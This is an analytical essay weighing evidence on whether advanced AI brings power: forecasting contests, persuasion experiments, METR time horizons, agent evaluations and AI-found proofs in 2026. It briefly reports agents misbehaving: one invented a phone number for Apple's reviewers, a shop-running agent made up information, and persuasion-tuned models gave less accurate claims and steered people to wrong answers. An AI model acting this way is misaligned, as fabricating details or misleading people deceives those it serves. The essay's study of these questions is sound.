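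### What would count as outperforming people

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* said the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at forecasting was "already being falsified", though its own evidence still showed superforecasters about 20% ahead. It cited a projection that AI would catch up by mid-2027. AI caught up about a year sooner, which is a good reason to distrust slow extrapolations, but a tie is still consistent with the original prediction.

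Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their wording needs to be more precise. They aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting. If bots outperformed people only because their probabilities were better calibrated, skeptics could call the lead minor, while proponents could count it as a win.

The Brier score also doesn't measure cost. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and estimates that a team of superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. If both forecasts were equally accurate, they would get the same score, but someone using the AI could afford good forecasts for a thousand decisions. Skeptics can fairly reply that this is an advantage of quantity, which the definition of returns to intelligence holds equal, though it would still be an advantage in a contest for power.

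Evaluators can also choose different human baselines. ForecastBench uses superforecasters who mostly worked alone in 2024, Metaculus uses ten Pros who can talk to one another, and Good Judgment would prefer a team that keeps updating its forecasts over a longer period. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI for research. A team that can consult the best AI system should rarely do much worse than the system itself, so the prediction can hardly fail if such teams count as people with "simple automated tools".

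Finally, most of the questions are not about geopolitics. The Metaculus questions range from Tesla's deliveries to the price of gasoline, and all resolve within months. In the spring the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. Strategy also depends on conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts still think top superforecasters are better at them. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved position in the strategy game, change one thing and see what follows.

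### Changing minds and changing behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at getting people to act *against their own self-interest*, a condition that people often leave out. They criticize an earlier set of tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for not testing this. Some of those tests only asked people what they believed after talking to an AI system. Others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without any pressure.

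The best-known experiments since then have mostly measured attitudes. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites this study as evidence against the prediction. But agreeing a little more with a debating position had no consequences for participants, and the human debaters were not trained persuaders.

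A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested what makes AI persuasive in experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Making the models larger or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The results give skeptics some support, because general ability was not the main source of persuasive power. On the other hand, if cheap additional training produces large gains, developers can make AI much more persuasive without waiting for a more intelligent model.

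The experiment closest to the prediction comes from *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), in which Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in an online quiz. Either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed Claude's advice more often than the humans', including when it was wrong and following it reduced their pay.

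Whether this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on what counts as acting against one's own interest. The quiz takers lost money, but they thought they were choosing the right answer. A skeptic could say the prediction covers only sacrifices people make knowingly, but that reading would exclude most fraud, because victims usually believe they are helping themselves. A skeptic could also point out that the stakes were small and that paid volunteers are not professional con artists.

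*AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions much more serious cases, including suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. The stakes in these cases were clearly high, but there is no comparison group, so we can't tell from them how much the chatbot contributed or whether a manipulative person would have had less influence. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some tragedies would follow conversations with them even if the conversations had no effect.

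Researchers can't ethically fill this gap by trying to talk volunteers into serious harm. Records of real scams might be a better source, if investigators could compare how often targets give in to AI systems and to experienced criminals, and how much they lose. Even if AI systems were no more convincing than human swindlers, they would pose a danger that the prediction doesn't cover, because one system could talk to thousands of people at once and would need to convince only a few.

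## AI agents in real-world work: failures, successes and the claim that AI is not yet an agent

Skeptics point out that several years of capable AI have given neither the systems nor their users much new power. In May 2026 Thompson noted that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose work had looked easy to automate. Thompson quoted Chollet, who said that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, even translation or customer support.

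Proponents can accept all of this and reply that they are worried about strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. They think the modest effects of today's AI are weak evidence of what strong AGI would do.

### The threshold argument

This reply assumes a threshold. As long as people have to direct and check an AI system, their time limits what it can achieve, and once they don't, that limit disappears. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how large the difference could be. If AI does a share f of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

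1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work in a project doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the last few percent, so a system that does nearly all the work could have modest effects compared with one that does all of it.

The argument takes a piece of evidence away from skeptics but gives proponents none. If both sides expect ordinary effects before the threshold, the likelihood ratio of ordinary effects is about 1, so those effects favor neither side. Proponents still have to show in some other way that crossing the threshold would bring power. They also can't present a commercial success as a preview of strong AGI if they would have dismissed a failure as premature.

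Amdahl's law also limits how much the argument can explain away. A project should already run ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, so large effects should appear in any field that reaches 90%, well before AI does all the work. Ordinary growth in the economy as a whole is therefore some evidence that f, AI's share of the work, is still far below 1 in most work, but it doesn't show whether f will ever reach 1. Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow experiments and unwritten knowledge are reasons to doubt that it will.

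Thompson's figures are also weak evidence about power because competing firms can mostly buy the same AI models, so each may be able to do more without gaining an advantage over the others.

Proponents can always call evidence that AI's effects are ordinary premature if nobody says how capable AI must be before that evidence counts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define two thresholds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project. AI passes the lower one when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It passes the higher one, which is close to strong AGI, when it beats top experts at virtually all tasks. They think AI will probably reach the lower threshold in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give it a 35–65% chance of reaching the higher one before 2028. If AI passes both and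 its effects are still ordinary a few years later, proponents can no longer call the evidence premature.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed to get a length for each task. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
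2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the time, t, that the task takes a person.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

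The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may still be unreliable. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

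| METR's estimate published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

Long horizons are hard to measure because few of the tasks are long. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the margin of error for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, then in March called that forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure is close to the original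 forecast, though the tasks have changed.

Two independent reanalyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more strongly than they support the individual estimates. One, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

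Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have about as much difficulty with a 30-minute task as with a two-minute one. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This slightly favors proponents, because nearly all the growth in time horizons since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

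### Tasks that a program can't score

Proponents rely heavily on time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Skeptics object that every task used to measure time horizons has an answer a program can check.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmark scores may rise faster than usefulness. Benchmark designers have to specify each task precisely and score it automatically. But "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for", so developers can train models on very similar tasks.

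METR agrees with much of this. It says the people it times are like new hires who don't know the project, and warns that experienced staff would be faster. It has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

METR's November update added some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

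AI companies' internal figures suggest that agents do much worse at ordinary work than on benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a time horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's 27-hour figure. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

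*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of AI time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of the gap, since Naam inferred METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark results. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a gap of this size conflicts more with a common reading of METR's chart than with METR's own view.

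Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed at that factor and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given time horizon in real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If it keeps growing, proponents can't use METR's trend to predict when AI will do real research alone.

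### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues call their alternative to benchmarks "open-world evaluations". Evaluators give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. They help when something incidental blocks it, such as a CAPTCHA, and then study the record of its actions. This can show what agents are capable of at their best. But they run each experiment only once or a few times, so the results are hard to reproduce and can't reliably rank models.

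Their first experiment was part of CRUX, a joint project of researchers with differing expectations about AI. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed, and told it to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in whether the agent could prepare a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review.

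The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. The whole experiment cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent checked every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, it cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

The agent also made two significant errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The sound switch in the finished app doesn't work. People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues consider only one intervention avoidable. The others were due to Apple's requirements or problems with the experiment's setup.

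Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known skeptics, designed the test themselves and concluded that the agent came extremely close to doing everything alone, though a skeptic could object that the app was simple and that people had spent eight hours preparing the system. The two researchers warned Apple a month before publishing that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

The ten-day wait also shows how an institution can limit the benefits of speed, because an agent that built the app instantly would have published it only 45 minutes sooner.

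Publishing an app doesn't test power, because nobody was trying to stop the agent. Kapoor and colleagues also describe an experiment that came closer to testing it, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still manipulated it into giving everything away. The models are now old, but unlike software benchmarks, the experiment tested whether an agent could keep control of resources when people tried to take them.

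### Two research questions, two rejections

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review, but this is weak evidence of research ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore tried what they call shadow evaluations. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An agent worked on each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and at least one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

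One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and credits for running experiments on specialized chips.

| Authors' grade | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
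| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents were good at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves. The researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

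The agents then gave up on their best ideas too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, though it had 110 hours left.

Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents added caveats and weakened their claims, but never started again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

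Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the results. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Of the eleven who answered questions about specific failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix and seven expected them to cherry-pick results, but the agents did neither. The collaborators were roughly right about the agents' judgment but too pessimistic about their engineering and honesty.

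Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They tested only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The study also didn't give human researchers the same task. The agents fell short of a top conference paper, but the original researchers had worked on their questions for months, so the grades don't show how the agents compare with a good researcher who has six days.

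Proponents could also blame the failures on the software that ran the agents, or on the model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes the software a less likely cause. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

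Two later projects address parts of the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had AI systems review five papers that agents had written on questions of their own choosing. The reviewers rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty, and placed them at or below conference workshop level. The human authors reached similar verdicts, but AI reviewers can share the agents' blind spots. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists choose the direction of the research, so a weak result points to poor execution rather than a poor choice of question.

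### Can anyone still say that AI is not an agent?

In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that AI could pursue a goal for long without direction at each step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one part of the video game *Pokémon Red* for almost 80 hours. The shadow evaluation agents ran their own experiments for six days and decided what to try next, so they were agents in that sense, though not very good researchers. At the end of 2026, neither side can dismiss evidence just by saying that AI is not yet an agent.

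Chollet's remark about supervision is narrower and easier to check, because a single job that AI performs from end to end would refute it. AI developers and evaluators also describe the remaining limits in terms of what people still do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge the results. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial advance on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

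Critics of today's agents now make more specific complaints. They say agents are unreliable, which fits the gap between a system's 50% and 99% time horizons. They also say agents don't keep learning. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they kept notes on what they had learned. A third complaint is that agents are not general enough. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision than on software tasks.

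Proponents can also use these complaints to argue that current systems are below the threshold. But if they cite a new limit each time AI overcomes the last one, the threshold argument cannot be refuted. So it helps to ask whether someone gave each reason for discounting evidence before the result it explains, and what evidence would show that the reason no longer applies.

| Discount | Used by | Stated beforehand? | What would end it |
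|---|---|---|---|
| Successes are on checkable tasks | Skeptics | Yes, before METR's November results | Success at work that experts have to judge |
| Successes are selected | Skeptics | Yes, before the shadow evaluations | Evaluators who report every attempt |
| Successes depended on human help | Skeptics | Partly, since CRUX set out to count interventions | A success without avoidable help |
| Failures are snapshots of models that developers will soon replace | Proponents | Often, but rarely with a date | The same failure in much later models |
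| Current AI is below the threshold | Proponents | Yes, with definitions and forecasts | Ordinary effects after AI passes the threshold |

Skeptics who credit human help for an agent's successes should also consider the help it had when it failed. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents in the shadow evaluation another 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The authors still rejected the papers, which makes the evidence against the agents somewhat stronger.

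Proponents have good reason to discount an agent's failure as a snapshot of current models. Newer models can usually do what older ones did, so failures become outdated faster than successes. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 and plan to repeat their work with stronger ones. But this discount gives no reason to think that the next model will succeed, and proponents need to set a date after which they will stop using it.

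By its own measurements, OpenAI met its goal of building a research intern by September 2026. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a possible date for repeating the shadow evaluations. If they still ended in clear rejections, it would be hard to attribute that to outdated models. If the authors accepted the papers, skeptics could no longer say that AI succeeds only on checkable tasks, though they could still doubt that skill at research leads to power.

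## AI proofs in mathematics in 2026

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof step by step, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had no automatic way to find out that their papers were weak. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that leading experts had failed to solve for decades. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on October 6 alone. Proponents can cite these results as research well above the human level, while skeptics can reply that mathematics is a closed world, like Go.

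### Two problems and who solved them

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number, x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is at most roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

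On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

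The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

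The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude could not prove this, but had raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". By October, AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts were able to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

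The second problem, which is more practical, concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins a group of towns. An algorithm has to look at every possible link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to their number. The best method that made no random choices was slower than this by a factor of at most about four for any network that could exist. Removing that factor was an open problem for decades.

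On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that removes it. In a statement quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

People also supplied the mathematics that the AI systems had learned from. An AI system solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours, but that figure leaves out the human research behind the solution. Quanta Magazine describes 2013 work in which Hou and Luo used computer simulations to look for a case where a related set of equations might break down. This supports Hanson's view that accumulated content matters, but every expert in the field had access to the same content and none had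 solved the problem.

People are now struggling to absorb the results. One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, found the AI's paper impossible to read without AI help. The mathematician Daniel Litt expects AI to surpass people at most or all of mathematics soon, but he warns in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that badly designed institutions could still cause human understanding, and perhaps mathematical progress, to stall. Skeptics expect bottlenecks of this kind, but this one may slow AI systems less than people, since a system can build on a theorem whose proof has been checked even if nobody understands it.

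### How closed is mathematics?

Mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and results that are easy to check. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematics, unlike most sciences, "is not experimental". With no laboratory work to wait for, an AI system can try thousands of approaches as fast as it can compute.

The comparison skeptics make here predates the proofs. In December 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* used it to predict such proofs, arguing that AI will beat humans at any task with "sufficiently clear success criteria". People who hold that view can fairly say that they expected AI to succeed in mathematics.

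Mathematics is more open than Go in other ways. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a mathematician can introduce any concept, and most possible concepts are useless. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depends on a newly invented code (a way of representing information) that no one could have included in a list of moves for the AI. Moshkovitz compared the code with two that experts already used and called it "alien craziness".

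Feedback is also scarcer in mathematics than in Go, where every game has a winner. A failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis may give no hint of how close it came. Checking a finished proof is easy, but it can be very hard to tell whether half of a proof is on the right track.

Mathematics has no opponent, so it is a worse model of a struggle for power than Go. A trained adversary could beat the Go program KataGo, but no opponent can make a correct proof fail, so a system could excel at mathematics and still be easy to trick, as the agent running Anthropic's shop was.

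The 2026 proofs refute the closed-world objection if it means that AI excels only at choosing from a fixed list of options. But they are what we would expect if it means that AI excels where people can state a goal exactly and check success easily.

Yudkowsky draws the boundary in almost the same place. In a comment reprinted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", and he worries that this includes making better AI. Tasks like persuading a parliament or winning a war mostly fall outside that category. The two sides could therefore agree about what mathematics shows and still disagree about how many routes to power consist of testable tasks.

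Skeptics can fairly object that a list of 372 successes leaves out the failures, as they do about AI-written papers. Yudkowsky agrees that this doubt was reasonable for earlier results. But he argues that it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Anthropic had also published Claude's earlier failure.

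Naming a test in advance prevents people from choosing the evidence afterwards, but it doesn't make the result strong evidence. Someone who expected AI to master every task whose results can be checked, and little else, would also have predicted the proof.

### Matrix multiplication: a stall and a ceiling

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run AI models. The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so two 2-by-2 matrices take eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen reportedly tried to prove that eight was the minimum, but instead found a method that takes seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

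The saving grows with the size of the matrices. To multiply two large matrices, you can cut each into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and use Strassen's trick again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. Researchers use ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many experts expected it to be exactly 2.

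The dates and exponents in the table come mainly from Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The last column shows 10,000 raised to each exponent, without the constant factors that real methods also have.

| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 3.19 billion |
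| Alman and colleagues, 2024 | 2.371339 | 3.06 billion |
| Google DeepMind's AI, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion |
| OpenAI's AI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many experts had hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication used a theory of Strassen's in a new way. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how several researchers then proved the result again in their own ways. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out an explicit method for people to follow.

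On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. Maier explains that the proof works by contradiction. If some method did beat 9/4, one could use it to compress a certain kind of computing network again and again. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated compression would eventually take them below it, so the faster method can't exist.

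Proponents can point out that between 1990 and 2024, some of the best people in the field lowered the exponent by less than 0.005, and that AI then lowered it by 0.12 in about two months. Before the AI result, this slow progress would have been a good example for Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find, but a much better idea was available all along. Humans had stopped well short of the limit without being able to tell, and the AI Futures Project suspects the same is true of forecasting.

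Skeptics can point out that even an AI system a million times more intelligent than GPT-6.2 Astra could not get the exponent below 9/4. In August the exponent seemed able to fall by as much as 0.371, but only a third of that was possible. The practical benefit is also small. Even ignoring constant factors, the AI's improvement saves only two-thirds of the work at n = 10,000, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

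The ceiling applies only to exact answers for arbitrary matrices, computed by methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole entries. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no such proof for circuits that work on individual bits, although most experts expect the same limit there. Someone who can accept an approximation, exploit a pattern in the numbers or buy more chips may not need a better exponent. Intelligence can therefore help find another way to reach the goal behind the task, even though it can't break a proved limit.

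Experts have also believed in ceilings that turned out not to exist. Since 1999, many researchers had assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether any set of answers satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In October OpenAI proved it false with a method whose time grows roughly as

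2^(n log log n / √log n)

This still grows very fast, but more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists other supposed limits that researchers had derived from the hypothesis.

Experts therefore expected too much room for improvement in matrix multiplication and too little in 3-SAT. Both mistakes persisted through decades of expert attention, even though the questions can be stated exactly. This is a reason to distrust confident claims from either side about how far ability in strategy or persuasion can exceed the human level, since nobody can settle those questions with a proof.

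### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view the most. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Part of Patel's evidence comes from inside AI companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, and Patel treats it as a preview of AI research.

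Patel is answering a criticism by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept is often worth more than a solved problem. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and they can measure whether one does. Progress in AI also often comes from combining known ideas, which takes persistence and wide knowledge. Patel cites a researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

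AI research may not be checkable in the way that proofs are, which is the weak point of the argument. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who says that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These examples are reasonable, but testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which costs far more than checking a proof. The agents' failure at open-ended AI research in the shadow evaluations also counts against Patel, though the graders wanted a good paper and Patel's argument requires only measurable improvement.

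In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself over the next three years using a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that such a feedback loop would continue for long, and Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

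Aaronson had thought that proving any limit on matrix multiplication above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, his own field. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), written after the 9/4 proof, he said he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was near. Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a long wait, and says it never occurred to him that anyone would prove 9/4 optimal.

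In September, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved major problems in mathematics. He objects to people who now say they always expected this and name some later achievement as the real test. His objection is fair to anyone who did agree to the earlier test, but it doesn't apply to skeptics whose stated doubts were about something else.

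Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly in that position. Their argument that people are already close to the limit depends on chance, which has no effect on whether a theorem is true. The proofs are stronger evidence against their claim that machines far outperform people mainly where people are too slow, unless decades of failing to find an idea count as slowness. Hanson could call a proof-finding system another good tool, as he did AlphaGo Zero, but that is harder to maintain when the same general-purpose models also write software and hold conversations.

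### When AI becomes capable, and what that brings

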